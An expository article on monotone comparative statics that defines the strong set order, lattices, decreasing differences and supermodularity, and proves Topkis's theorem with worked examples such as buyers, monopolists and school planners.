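# Monotone comparative statics: when the set of best choices rises or falls with a parameter

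## The question and the strong set order

Monotone comparative statics is a part of economic theory and operations research that studies when the best choices in an optimisation problem all move in one direction as a parameter changes. Comparative statics means comparing a model's solutions at different values of a parameter, such as a price, a tax rate or the riskiness of an asset. "Monotone" means that the results give the direction of the change, up or down, but not its size. The methods apply to problems with several best choices, to quantities that come in whole units, and to payoffs that jump or have kinks, all of which an older approach based on derivatives has trouble with.

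Consider a buyer who chooses a quantity x of some good at a price of t per unit. If x units are worth v(x) to the buyer in money, the buyer's payoff is f(x, t) = v(x) − tx. Most people would expect the buyer to buy less when the price rises, though someone who spends much of a small income on the good may buy more. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) recalled the "Giffen" case of Irish peasants who depended so heavily on potatoes that a higher potato price impoverished them and drove them to buy more potatoes. This cannot happen to the buyer here, because each unit of money spent lowers the payoff by exactly one, however rich or poor the buyer is. Whether the buyer buys less at a higher price therefore depends only on v, and we need to know almost nothing about v to answer the question.

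More generally, let the objective f(x, t) be the payoff from choice x when the parameter is t. The argmax correspondence M assigns to each t the set M(t) of all choices that maximise f(x, t). It is called a correspondence rather than a function because its value is a set, which may contain one choice, several, or none.

### The calculus answer

At a best quantity strictly inside the permitted range, the payoff has zero slope in x, so v′(x) = t. Call the solution x*(t) and differentiate both sides with respect to t. This gives v″(x*(t)) · x*′(t) = 1, and so x*′(t) = 1/v″(x*(t)). If v″ is negative everywhere, meaning that each further unit is worth less than the one before, the quantity falls as the price rises. With v(x) = 10x − x², for instance, the condition is 10 − 2x = t, the buyer takes (10 − t)/2 units, and every increase of 1 in the price cuts the purchase by half a unit. The same steps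 for a general objective give

x*′(t) = −(∂²f/∂x∂t) / (∂²f/∂x²).

The denominator is negative at a well-behaved maximum, so x* rises with t when the cross derivative ∂²f/∂x∂t is positive and falls when it is negative. This derivative measures how t changes the marginal payoff of x, and for the buyer it equals −1.

Differentiating x*(t) requires x* to have a derivative, which the implicit function theorem establishes. Sarver's *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (2023) lists four assumptions behind the argument: a solution exists for every t, f is twice continuously differentiable, f is strictly concave in x with a negative second derivative (so the solution is unique), and the solution lies in the interior of the choice set.

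These fail for a buyer who can take any amount from 0 to 4 and has v(x) = 6x² − x³. A small amount of this good is of little use by itself, and the average value per unit, 6x − x², rises to 9 at x = 3 and then declines. At a price of 9 the first-order condition 12x − 3x² = 9 has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 3. The payoff is −4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 3. Buying nothing also gives 0, although x = 0 does not satisfy the first-order condition. So M(9) = {0, 3}, and the best choice is not unique. At any price slightly below 9 the buyer takes a little more than 3 units, and at any price above 9 the buyer takes none, so the best choice jumps at 9 and is at a corner above it.

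The derivative formula is also misleading in this example at x = 1, where it gives 1/v″(1) = 1/6, as though demand rose with the price. This point is a local minimum of the payoff, so its movement is irrelevant to what the buyer does. Sarver notes that, in general, when the objective is not concave, a critical point with a positive second derivative moves in the "wrong" direction, while the true maximisers still move in the expected one.

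Sarver's main example is a monopolist who chooses output x to maximise P(x)x − C(x, t), where P(x) is the price at which x units sell and t is a parameter that affects cost. Profit is concave if P is decreasing and concave and cost is strictly convex, but Sarver considers a concave P much less realistic than a decreasing one. The cross derivative of profit is −∂²C/∂x∂t, which does not involve P. The shape of demand therefore affects whether the formula is valid but not its sign, which is a good reason to suspect that no assumption about demand is needed.

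For the buyer, two inequalities are enough. Let x be any best quantity at price t, and let x′ be any best quantity at a higher price t′. Because each is best at its own price,

v(x) − tx ≥ v(x′) − tx′ and v(x′) − t′x′ ≥ v(x) − t′x.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the v terms gives (t′ − t)(x − x′) ≥ 0. Since t′ exceeds t, x is at least x′. The proof works for any v that has best quantities at both prices, including the S-shaped v above, and it works when quantities come in whole units.

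With enough smoothness, derivatives can show that the quantity bought strictly falls as the price rises, and how fast. The two-inequality proof can only establish that the quantity never rises, because a buyer who values each of the first five units at 3 and further units at nothing will take five units at a price of 1 and also at a price of 2. (Here "decreasing" means never rising and "increasing" means never falling, unless "strictly" comes before them.) For this reason, Strulovici and Weber regard differential and order-based methods as complements in *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis*, a paper on finding parameter changes that move solutions in one direction.

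### Why comparing sets needs a definition

The two-inequality proof shows that every best quantity at the lower price is at least as large as every best quantity at the higher price. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, call a set A "completely lower" than B when every element of A is at or below every element of B. This condition is too strong to define a falling set of best choices once the parameter does something other than multiply the quantity.

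Suppose the seller drops the unit price and charges a single entry fee t, so that a buyer's payoff is v(x) − t from taking x ≥ 1 units and 0 from taking none. Let v(1) = 4 and v(2) = v(3) = 10. The set of best choices is {2, 3} at every fee below 10, {0, 2, 3} at a fee of exactly 10, and {0} at every fee above 10. A buyer might take two units when the fee is 5 and three when it is 6, but the higher fee did not cause the larger purchase, because the buyer is indifferent between two and three units at both fees. A useful definition should not count this as a failure of monotonicity. Under the "completely lower" comparison it is one, because {2, 3} is not completely lower than itself.

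### Joins, meets and lattices

The standard definition also covers choices with several components, such as a firm's choice of capital and labour, so it requires some extra terms.

A partial order is a relation "at least as high as" with three properties. Every element is at least as high as itself. If x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. If x and y are each at least as high as the other, they are the same element. The order is called "partial" because it may leave some elements unranked against each other. In the usual order on pairs of numbers, one pair is at least as high as another when it is at least as large in both components. So (3, 4) is above (2, 4), but (2, 5) and (3, 4) are not comparable because each is larger in one component.

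The join of two elements is their least upper bound, the lowest element that is at least as high as both. The meet is their greatest lower bound. For pairs of numbers, the join has the larger entry in each position and the meet has the smaller, so the join of (2, 5) and (3, 4) is (3, 5) and their meet is (2, 4). If two elements are comparable, their join is the higher one and their meet is the lower one. Any two numbers on the number line are comparable, so their join and meet are their maximum and minimum.

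A lattice is a partially ordered set, such as the plane, in which any two elements have a join and a meet. A sublattice is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and the meet of any two of its elements, both computed in the larger lattice. For example, the set {(0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2)} is a lattice, because the lowest element of the set above both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 2). It is not a sublattice of the plane, because the join of those two points in the plane is (1, 1), which is not in the set.

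Every subset of the number line is a sublattice, so the distinction matters only when there are two or more choice variables. It then rules out some of the most familiar problems in economics. A consumer with one coin, facing two goods that cost one coin each, can afford (1, 0) or (0, 1) but not their join, (1, 1). The University of Wisconsin notes *Lecture 5* point out that budget sets are not sublattices for this reason, and that the set of input combinations that produce at least a given output is not one either. A product set, in which the decision-maker picks each component from its own list whatever the others are, is always a sublattice. A firm that can hire any amount of capital together with any amount of labour chooses from such a set.

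### The strong set order

Let A and B be subsets of a lattice. B is above A in the strong set order if, for every a in A and b in B, the join of a and b is in B and their meet is in A.

For sets of real numbers, this means that if we pick one number from each set, the larger must belong to the upper set and the smaller to the lower set. If A = {1, 2} and B = {2, 3}, the possible pairs are (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 3). In every pair the larger number is in B and the smaller is in A, so B is above A.

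Now take A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4}. B is not above A in the strong set order, even though its smallest and largest elements are each one higher than A's. If we pick 3 from A and 2 from B, the larger number, 3, is missing from B, and the smaller, 2, is missing from A. With the gaps filled in, {2, 3, 4} is above {1, 2, 3}, and the interval from 2 to 4 is above the interval from 1 to 3.

The two cases are treated differently because A and B are sets of best choices from the same menu, A at a low parameter and B at a high one. If the sets are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, a person may move from 3 down to 2 as the parameter rises, but both options are best before and after the change, so the person is switching between equally good options, as with the entry fee. If the sets are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the same move happens because 3 is strictly better than 2 at the low parameter and strictly worse at the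 high one. The higher parameter has made a lower choice more attractive, which monotonicity is supposed to rule out.

Sarver states the definition for the line in a form that captures this: B is above A exactly when, for every a in A and b in B with a > b, a is also in B and b is also in A. Elements found only in A therefore lie below everything in B, elements found only in B lie above everything in A, and elements in both sets lie in between. In the fee example, {2, 3} is above {0, 2, 3}, and the choice 0, which is best only at the higher fee, lies below the others.

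In two dimensions, one set can be above another in the strong set order even when some of their points are not comparable. Let A = {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and B = {(0, 1), (1, 1)}. The point (1, 0) in A and the point (0, 1) in B are not comparable, but their join (1, 1) is in B and their meet (0, 0) is in A. In every other pair, the point in A is below the point in B, so B is above A.

An argmax correspondence is increasing when M(t′) is above M(t) for every t′ higher than t, and decreasing when M(t) is above M(t′). Changing the sign of the parameter turns the decreasing case into the increasing one. For example, *Lecture 5* replaces the input price w with −w, so a firm's demand for an input that is decreasing in w becomes increasing in −w.

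Several properties make the order workable, and most have short proofs.

For single points, the strong set order is the ordinary order. {b} is above {a} exactly when the join of a and b is b and their meet is a, that is, when b is at least as high as a. So when the optimum is unique, a theorem about the strong set order becomes a statement about a rising or falling choice.

If A and B are sets of numbers, each with a largest and a smallest element, and B is above A, then the largest element of B is at least the largest of A, and the smallest element of B is at least the smallest of A. To see the first part, compare the largest element of A with any element of B. The larger of the two is in B, so the largest element of B is at least as large as the largest of A. The same argument with the smaller of two numbers proves the second part. The converse is false, since {2, 4} has a larger maximum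 and minimum than {1, 3} but is not above it. So if M is increasing in the parameter, the largest and smallest best choices are too, when they exist, which gives a definite prediction even when there are ties. Other ways of picking from M(t) may go up and down within the ties.

The order is transitive on non-empty sets. Suppose B is above A and C is above B. Take a in A, b in B and c in C, and write ∨ for join and ∧ for meet. Because C is above B, b ∧ c is in B. Because B is above A, a ∨ (b ∧ c) is also in B. Joining this with c gives an element of C, since C is above B, and the result is a ∨ c because b ∧ c lies below c. The mirror-image steps put a ∧ c in A. Transitivity can fail when B is empty. The empty set satisfies the definition trivially in both directions, so it is above {5} and below {1}, but {1} is not above {5}. Sarver still finds this convention useful because it lets one study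 the direction of change separately from the existence of a solution.

If two non-empty sets A and B are each above the other, they are equal. For any a in A and b in B, the meet a ∧ b is in B because A is above B. The join of a with a ∧ b is then also in B because B is above A, and this join is a itself. So every element of A is in B, and by the same reasoning every element of B is in A.

A set is above itself in the strong set order only if it is a sublattice, meaning that it contains the join and meet of any two of its elements. Every subset of the line is a sublattice, but some subsets of the plane are not. Suppose a firm wants one of two machines and doesn't care which, so its best choices are {(1, 0), (0, 1)} at every value of the parameter. The argmax correspondence is constant, yet it is not increasing in the strong set order, because the join (1, 1) is missing. Substitutes often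 produce sets like this, so the requirement excludes some common cases. When the argmax correspondence is increasing and its values are non-empty, each best choice at the lower parameter has a best choice at least as high at the higher parameter, namely its join with any element of the upper set. Likewise, each best choice at the higher parameter has a best choice at least as low at the lower parameter, namely its meet with any element of the lower set. The weak set order requires only that these higher and lower best choices exist.

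### From Samuelson to Milgrom and Shannon

Strulovici and Weber cite John Hicks's work of 1939 and Samuelson's of 1941 on comparative statics. They name the implicit function theorem as the standard tool, apart from solving a model outright, until order-based methods arrived. Samuelson wanted to find out which observable facts follow from the assumption that somebody is maximising something. His Nobel lecture gives the example of a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs and sells its output along a demand curve. If revenue is a smooth, strongly concave function of the inputs, then at the optimum each partial derivative of revenue equals the price of that input. Differentiating these ninety-nine equations gives a ninety-nine by ninety-nine matrix of second derivatives, whose inverse contains the response of every input to every price. The matrix is symmetric and negative definite, so the diagonal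 entries of its inverse are negative, and raising the price of one input with the other prices fixed reduces the purchase of that input. Less obviously, symmetry implies that if a higher price for fertiliser makes the firm buy more caviar, a higher price for caviar must make it buy more fertiliser.

Concavity does not determine whether a higher fertiliser price raises or lowers purchases of caviar. With two inputs, the answer depends on whether more of one raises or lowers the marginal revenue from the other, and with ninety-nine it depends on the whole matrix of second derivatives. Samuelson also did not think every result required smoothness. His lecture mentions a relation between areas on a diagram of input demand curves that holds even in linear programming, where the surfaces have corners and edges and unique partial derivatives do not exist.

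Operations researchers also studied the question. Arthur Veinott of Stanford worked on inventory theory, dynamic programming (the optimisation of decisions taken in sequence) and lattice programming (optimisation over lattices). When the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS) gave him its John von Neumann Theory Prize, it described the common theme of his and his students' research as the search for "structure in optimal solutions" (INFORMS, 2007). Donald Topkis worked on the same problems from the late 1960s. *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (Topkis, 1978) gave general conditions under which optimal solutions are increasing in a parameter that may affect both the objective and the feasible set. The title refers to minimising because operations researchers usually minimise costs. Minimising a submodular function is the same as maximising its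 negative, which is supermodular.

It is a little unclear who introduced the strong set order. Strulovici and Weber attribute it to Veinott in 1989, while Amir and Rietzke cite Topkis's 1978 paper for its transitivity. It was also not the only way to compare sets of best choices. *Subextremal functions and lattice programming* works with five ways in which one set of minimisers can be lower than another, and characterises the functions that go with each.

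Economists took up these ideas around 1990, at first mostly in game theory. Xavier Vives and, separately, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used supermodular payoffs to study games in which one player's higher action makes higher actions more attractive to the others. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994), which had circulated since 1991, applied the method across economic theory, including the competitive firm, the monopolist, oligopoly, consumer and growth theory, and general equilibrium. Its main result is a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of solutions to be monotone in the parameters. The condition depends only on how f ranks choices at each t, so it still holds after any strictly increasing rescaling of payoffs, even a different one for each t. Topkis's conditions may not, because they compare the sizes of payoff differences.

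## Topkis's condition with one choice variable: decreasing differences

In the calculus answer, the sign of a cross derivative gave the direction of the buyer's response. Topkis and the economists who followed him use the same idea without derivatives. They take any two choices and look at how the difference between the two payoffs changes with the parameter.

An objective f(x, t) has decreasing differences if any two choices x′ > x and any two parameter values t′ > t satisfy the inequality

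f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≤ f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

On the left is the gain from raising the choice from x to x′ at the higher parameter, and on the right is that gain at the lower parameter. So the gain never grows as the parameter rises, though it may be negative or positive throughout. Increasing differences reverses the inequality.

Rearranging the condition gives f(x′, t′) − f(x′, t) ≤ f(x, t′) − f(x, t), which is often easier to recognise. In this form, the condition is that a rise in the parameter hurts more (or helps less) at a higher choice. For example, a price rise from t to t′ costs a buyer of x units (t′ − t)x, which increases with x.

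### Checking the condition

Take a buyer who can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, worth 0, 1, 6 and 7 in total, at a price of t each. One unit is of little use without a second, as with shoes or stereo speakers. The payoff is f(x, t) = b(x) − tx with b = (0, 1, 6, 7):

| Units x | Value b(x) | Payoff at t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
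| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The gains from the first, second and third units are 1 − t, 5 − t and 1 − t, which all fall as t rises. The gain from any larger increase is a sum of these gains, so it also falls, and the objective has decreasing differences.

If x varies continuously and f has a continuous derivative in x, decreasing differences holds exactly when ∂f/∂x never rises with t. The gain from x to x′ is the integral of ∂f/∂x between them, so if ∂f/∂x never rises with t, neither does the gain. The converse follows from dividing the gain by x′ − x and letting the interval shrink. Sarver lists two more tests for increasing differences, and both carry over with the signs reversed. Decreasing differences holds exactly when ∂f/∂t never rises with x, provided t varies continuously, and exactly when ∂²f/∂x∂t is never positive, provided both variables do. The test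 on ∂f/∂t works even when x comes in whole units. For the shoe buyer, ∂f/∂t = −x, which falls as x rises.

The cross derivative has to keep its sign over the whole range of choices, whereas the calculus formula needed the sign only at the optimum. A concave payoff has a single peak that moves a little at a time, but without concavity the best choice may jump across the range, so the sign also matters at the choices in between.

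If the gain from a higher choice never grows as t rises, it never shrinks as −t rises, so replacing t with −t turns decreasing differences into increasing differences. Reversing the choice has the same effect. If y = 3 − x is the number of units the buyer leaves in the shop, the payoff has increasing differences in y and t. Reversing both x and t preserves decreasing differences. With one choice variable, it is therefore enough to prove the theorem for one of the two conditions.

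### The theorem and its proof

Let the choice set X be any set of real numbers. If f has decreasing differences, then M(t) is decreasing in the strong set order.

To prove it, take t′ > t, any x in M(t) and any x′ in M(t′). The larger of x and x′ has to belong to M(t) and the smaller to M(t′). If x ≥ x′, this is true already. Suppose instead that x′ > x, so that the choice at the higher parameter is the larger one. Then

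0 ≤ f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′), because x′ is a best choice at t′;

f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≤ f(x′, t) − f(x, t), by decreasing differences;

f(x′, t) − f(x, t) ≤ 0, because x is a best choice at t.

The chain starts and ends at 0, so both gains equal 0. This means x′ is exactly as good as x at t, so x′ is in M(t). Similarly, x is exactly as good as x′ at t′, so x is in M(t′). The larger choice is in M(t) and the smaller in M(t′), as required.

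The decision-maker can therefore make a higher choice at a higher parameter value only if they are indifferent between the two choices at both parameter values. The proof does not use slopes or curvature, and X can have gaps.

For the shoe buyer, the table gives M(1) = {2, 3}, M(2) = {2}, M(3) = {0, 2} and M(4) = {0}. Each set is below the one before it in the strong set order. Over all prices, the buyer takes three units below a price of 1, two units between 1 and 3, and nothing above 3. The buyer never takes exactly one, because one unit is at least as good as none only if the price is 1 or less, and at least as good as two only if the price is 5 or more. There is no derivative in x here, and drawing a smooth curve through the four points would not help much, because the buyer stops buying when the price exceeds the average value of two units, 6/2 = 3, rather than the value of the next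 unit.

The proof assumes that x′ is available at t and x is available at t′. Topkis's general conditions from 1978 also let the set of permitted choices depend on the parameter. With one variable, suppose the permitted set X(t) is decreasing in the strong set order. If x is in X(t), x′ is in X(t′) and x′ > x, then by the definition of that order x′ is in X(t) and x is in X(t′), so the three-line proof above still holds. For example, a buyer with only three coins can afford the quantities x with tx ≤ 3 at price t. Raising t can only remove the largest quantities from this set, so the set is decreasing. At a price of 2 the buyer can afford only one shoe and buys none.

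### Strict versions

The theorem still allows choices in M(t) to move the wrong way when there are ties. This can happen in the entry-fee example because the gain from the third unit is zero at every fee, so it never grows as the fee rises.

Strictly decreasing differences rules this out. It requires the gain from x to x′ to be strictly smaller at t′ than at t, for every x′ > x and t′ > t. If x′ > x in the proof, the middle line becomes a strict inequality and the chain gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. So every best choice at the higher parameter is at or below every best choice at the lower one, a relation that Amir and Rietzke call "completely lower". *Lecture 5* calls the result the monotone selection theorem, because it covers any way of picking one element from each M(t). *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019) has a version for choice sets that need not be lattices.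 If a person buys two units at one price and three at a higher price, this refutes the strict condition but not the weak one, since the person may have been indifferent.

Any payoff of the form b(x) − tx has strictly decreasing differences, because the gain from raising x to x′ falls by x′ − x for each unit increase in the price t. But the best choice need not fall when the price rises. The shoe buyer takes two units at a price of 1.5 and also at 2.5. The best choice can stay the same because only whole units are available, or because it is already at the edge of the choice set, since a buyer who takes nothing cannot take less.

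A kink has the same effect on a continuous choice. *Lecture 5* gives the payoff tx for x ≤ 0 and (t − 3)x for x > 0, which has strictly increasing differences. For any t between 0 and 3, the payoff rises until x = 0 and falls afterwards, so the best choice is 0 at both t = 1 and t = 2. Raising t from 1 to 2 makes larger choices more attractive by adding 1 to the slope, but the slope drops by 3 at the kink, so it is still negative to the right of 0.

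Smoothness and an open choice set (one without end points, so that no best choice is at a corner) remove all these obstacles. Suppose ∂f/∂x is continuous in x and strictly lower at t′ than at t for every x. Then f has strictly decreasing differences by the integral argument, so any best choice x′ at t′ is at or below any best choice x at t. They can't be equal, because ∂f/∂x would then be zero at the same point for both parameter values, but it is strictly lower at t′. So x′ < x. This proof, written for minimisers, is in an appendix to *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). It doesn't require concavity and allows several best choices. Edlin and Shannon had already developed the same idea into a general theory in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics* (1998). They strengthen Milgrom and Shannon's condition to a differential one and argue from first-order conditions, for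 problems with and without binding constraints. Their applications include output decisions and optimal taxes.

The appendix result is useful in the paper on manipulable data, where the cross derivative changes sign. A designer, such as a search engine that ranks web pages, chooses how much weight β to give to a signal, knowing that people manipulate the signal more when it counts for more. The designer minimises an expected squared error L. One parameter, ρ, is the correlation between the quality the designer wants to measure and people's skill at manipulation. The cross derivative of L in β and ρ is 2kβ(3β − 2), where k > 0 grows with the scope for manipulation. It is negative for weights between 0 and 2/3 and positive above 2/3, so neither increasing nor decreasing differences holds over the whole range.

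At β = 2/3, however, the slope of L in β has the sign of k − 3/4, whatever ρ is. If k exceeds 3/4, the best weight is below 2/3 for every ρ. A higher ρ lowers the marginal loss there, so the best weight strictly rises with ρ. If k is below 3/4, the best weight is above 2/3 and strictly falls as ρ rises. So even when the condition fails globally, we can sometimes prove a monotone result by showing that the optimum stays in a region where the condition holds.

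### Two school planners

*Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) uses both forms of the condition in a model of schooling and shows where strict movement stops. A planner divides students' time between skill A, such as routine coding, and skill B, such as negotiation. The choice x is the time given to A. The parameter K is the amount of artificial intelligence (AI) in the economy. AI makes both skills easier to teach, but helps more with A, and it lowers the wage that A earns.

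A "naive" planner values both skills at fixed prices, equal to the wages at a starting level K₀. For this planner, more AI raises the return to time spent on A by more than the return to time spent on B, so the objective has strictly increasing differences in x and K, and x rises with K. An "informed" planner uses the wages that will prevail at K. The cross derivative of this planner's objective is the sum of a positive teaching effect and a negative wage effect. Peterson assumes that the wage effect is larger above K₀, which gives strictly decreasing differences, so x falls as K rises. The gap between the two planners' choices of x is zero at K₀ and grows as K rises above it.

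In the main text, Peterson uses the implicit function theorem to show that the gap grows strictly, assuming strictly concave objectives and solutions away from the limits. In an appendix, the planners can reach the limits. Once the naive planner gives all the time to A and the informed planner gives A none, further AI changes neither choice and the gap stays constant. The gap is then only weakly increasing, meaning that it never shrinks, and Peterson cites Topkis's theorem for this result.

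The informed planner moves away from A because the wage effect is assumed to outweigh the teaching effect. If the teaching effect were larger, the informed planner would also move towards A. Peterson's evidence comes from a pilot survey of 20 educators and an index built with language models. Across 90 skills, AI tends to be more likely to replace the skills it makes easier to teach, with a rank correlation of 0.377. The correlation supports the existence of both effects but cannot show which one is larger.

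The parameter can also be a label, such as which of two decision-makers is choosing. Peterson also compares how much teaching AI a school adopts with how much an informed planner would adopt at the same cost. The school's marginal benefit is higher at every level of adoption, because the school overvalues skill A and ignores harm to traits such as persistence. If t = 0 stands for the planner and t = 1 for the school, the objective has increasing differences, so the school adopts at least as much as the planner. When AI is cheap enough, both adopt it fully, so again the school doesn't adopt strictly more.

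### Adding terms and rescaling payoffs

The best argument for Topkis's condition is that it is easy to check term by term. If f and g both have decreasing differences, adding their two inequalities shows that f + g does too. A term that depends on x alone, such as revenue for Sarver's monopolist, doesn't affect the condition because the gain it adds from raising x is the same at every t. Peterson uses additivity when he adds a value for persistence and creativity to the informed planner's objective: the new term has strictly decreasing differences, so the sum does too. Averaging over uncertain states also preserves the condition, because an average is a weighted sum.

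Checking the pieces also shows when the best choice may not move in one direction. Sarver considers a firm that pays a set-up cost only if it produces anything, and finds that a parameter that lowers both the set-up cost and the marginal cost raises output. Suppose instead that newer technology has a higher set-up cost and a lower unit cost, and that one unit brings in 6 and two units 9. With a set-up cost of 1 and a unit cost of 4, the firm earns a profit of 1 from one unit and 0 from two, so it produces one. With costs of 3 and 2, it earns 1 from one unit and 2 from two, so it produces two. With costs of 8 and 1, it would lose money on either, so it shuts down. Output goes from 1 to 2 to 0 because the rising set-up cost makes it less attractive to start producing, while the falling unit cost makes it more attractive to expand, so the two differences move in opposite directions.

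Decreasing differences is necessary as well as sufficient for best choices to fall with t whatever function of x alone is added to the payoff. Suppose the condition fails, so that for some x′ > x and t′ > t the gain from x to x′ is G at t and a larger number G′ at t′. Choose c strictly between G and G′, and add a term that depends only on the choice. Let it be 0 at x, −c at x′, and low enough elsewhere that no other choice is best at t or t′. At t the net gain from x to x′ is G − c, which is negative, so x is best. At t′ it is G′ − c, which is positive, so the best choice rises to x′. Decreasing differences is therefore exactly the right condition for an analyst who knows how t enters the payoff but knows nothing about the terms in x alone.

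The weakness is that rescaling payoffs can destroy decreasing differences without changing any best choice. Suppose the shoe buyer's payoffs up to 1 stay as they are, and any excess over 1 is divided by ten. This rescaling is strictly increasing, so M(t) is the same at every price. The gain from the second unit was originally 4 at a price of 1 and 3 at a price of 2. After rescaling, the payoff of 4 becomes 1.3 and the payoff of 2 becomes 1.1, so the gain rises from 1.3 at the lower price to 2.1 at the higher one, and decreasing differences fails.

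This happens in ordinary models too. According to *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022), the objective in monopoly pricing lacks increasing differences but still satisfies single crossing, a weaker condition that uses only the ranking of choices. For example, suppose a seller with no costs can set a price of 1, 2 or 3. In a city, where customers can easily go elsewhere, 100, 60 and 30 people buy at these prices, and profits are 100, 120 and 90. In a village, where they cannot, 10, 9 and 8 people buy, and profits are 10, 18 and 24. The best price is 2 in the city and 3 in the village. But the gain from raising the price from 1 to 2 falls from 20 in the city to 8 in the village, because the village is small, while the gain from raising it from 2 to 3 rises from −30 to 6, so profit has neither increasing nor decreasing differences.

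Taking logarithms fixes this. The difference between the logs of two profits depends only on their ratio, and the ratios rise from 1.2 to 1.8 for the first step and from 0.75 to 1.33 for the second. Log profit therefore has increasing differences and ranks prices exactly as profit does, so the theorem applies.

The repair loses the robustness to added terms, however. Suppose the law caps the price at 2 and charges 10 for a licence to set a price above 1. In the city the seller makes 100 at a price of 1 and 110 at a price of 2, and still chooses 2. In the village the seller makes 10 at a price of 1 and 8 at a price of 2, and chooses 1. The same fixed charge in both places has reversed the comparison, so anyone who argues from log profits has to know there are no such charges.

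## Several choice variables: why decreasing differences are not enough

Suppose a shop owner can hire a guard (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and can install an alarm (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Net of their prices, the owner gains 3 from a guard alone, 2 from an alarm alone and only 2 from both, because the two provide mostly the same protection. The payoff is 3x + 2y − 3xy. If the price of a guard rises by 2, the payoff becomes x + 2y − 3xy. Let t = 0 stand for the old price and t = 1 for the new one.

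Someone opening a bakery faces a similar price rise. An oven (x) and an assistant (y) cost 1 each. Together they bring in 3, but neither brings in anything alone, so the payoff is −x − y + 3xy. When the price of an oven rises from 1 to 3, the payoff becomes −3x − y + 3xy.

| Choice (x, y) | Shop, t = 0 | Shop, t = 1 | Bakery, t = 0 | Bakery, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
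| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In both problems, the rise in t lowers the payoff of every choice with x = 1 by 2 and changes nothing else, so both payoffs have decreasing differences. The baker's best choice falls from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The shop owner's best choice moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is not a fall, because the owner drops the guard but buys the alarm. Decreasing differences can't rule this out, because it restricts only the gain from moving to a higher choice, and neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is higher than the other.

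The same thing can happen when the parameter changes both marginal payoffs in the same direction. In an example from Sarver, the payoff is 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y². Raising t by 1 adds 3 to the marginal payoff of x and 1 to that of y, so the payoff has increasing differences. But the first-order conditions give x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6 for t between 2/5 and 4, so y falls as t rises.

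Sarver suggests imagining two managers with the same objective. One sets x, the other sets y, and each responds to the other's last choice. At t = 1 both choose 0.5. When t rises to 2, they raise x to 1.25 and y to 0.75. Each increase lowers the marginal payoff of the other variable, so they cut x to 1.125 and y to 0.375. They then raise them to about 1.31 and 0.44, and the choices converge to x = 4/3 and y = 1/3.

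### Supermodularity

The managers would never reverse course if a higher x always made a higher y more attractive. Supermodularity expresses this without derivatives. A payoff f on a lattice is supermodular if, for any two choices a and b,

f(a ∨ b) + f(a ∧ b) ≥ f(a) + f(b).

If the reverse inequality always holds, f is submodular. The join of the guard alone and the alarm alone is (1, 1), and their meet is (0, 0). At t = 0 the left side is 2 + 0 and the right side is 3 + 2, so the shop's payoff is not supermodular. The bakery's payoff is supermodular, since 1 + 0 is more than −1 − 1.

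Rearranging gives f(a ∨ b) − f(b) ≥ f(a) − f(a ∧ b). Each side is the gain from raising the components in which a exceeds b. The other components are at b's levels on the left and at a's levels, which are no higher, on the right. So raising some components never lowers the gain from raising others. If the decision-maker can set each component freely, we need only check this for two components at a time, since we can get from b to a ∨ b by raising one component after another and adding up the gains. For a twice continuously differentiable payoff, the test is that ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 everywhere for all i ≠ j.

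The test does not involve the second derivative of f in any single component, so f may have increasing returns in each one. With only one choice variable, every payoff is supermodular, because the join and meet of two numbers are the numbers themselves. The one-variable theorem therefore did not need to assume supermodularity.

Sums of supermodular functions are supermodular, and adding a term that depends on one component alone doesn't change whether a function is supermodular. A firm's input costs therefore don't affect whether its profit is supermodular in the inputs if each input has a fixed unit price. In the Wisconsin notes *Lecture 6*, a firm produces z₁^α z₂^β z₃^γ from three inputs, with positive exponents. More of any input raises the marginal product of the others, so a rise in the price of one input lowers the use of all three.

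### Topkis's theorem and its proof

Let X be a lattice, let the parameter values form a partially ordered set, and let S(t) be the set of choices in X that are permitted at t. Topkis's theorem, in its decreasing form, has three conditions:

- f is supermodular in the choice at each t;
- f has decreasing differences in the choice and t;
- S(t) is decreasing in the strong set order.

Then M(t), the set of best choices in S(t), is decreasing in the strong set order.

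To prove it, take t′ > t, any b in M(t) and any a in M(t′). We have to show that a ∨ b is in M(t) and a ∧ b is in M(t′). The third condition makes a ∨ b available at t and a ∧ b available at t′. Then

0 ≤ f(a, t′) − f(a ∧ b, t′), because a is a best choice at t′;

f(a, t′) − f(a ∧ b, t′) ≤ f(a ∨ b, t′) − f(b, t′), by supermodularity;

f(a ∨ b, t′) − f(b, t′) ≤ f(a ∨ b, t) − f(b, t), by decreasing differences;

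f(a ∨ b, t) − f(b, t) ≤ 0, because b is a best choice at t.

The chain starts and ends at 0, so every difference in it is 0. Therefore a ∧ b is as good as a at t′, and a ∨ b is as good as b at t, which completes the proof.

For the shop, a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0). The argument fails at the step that uses supermodularity, because at t = 1 the alarm adds 2 without a guard but −1 with one.

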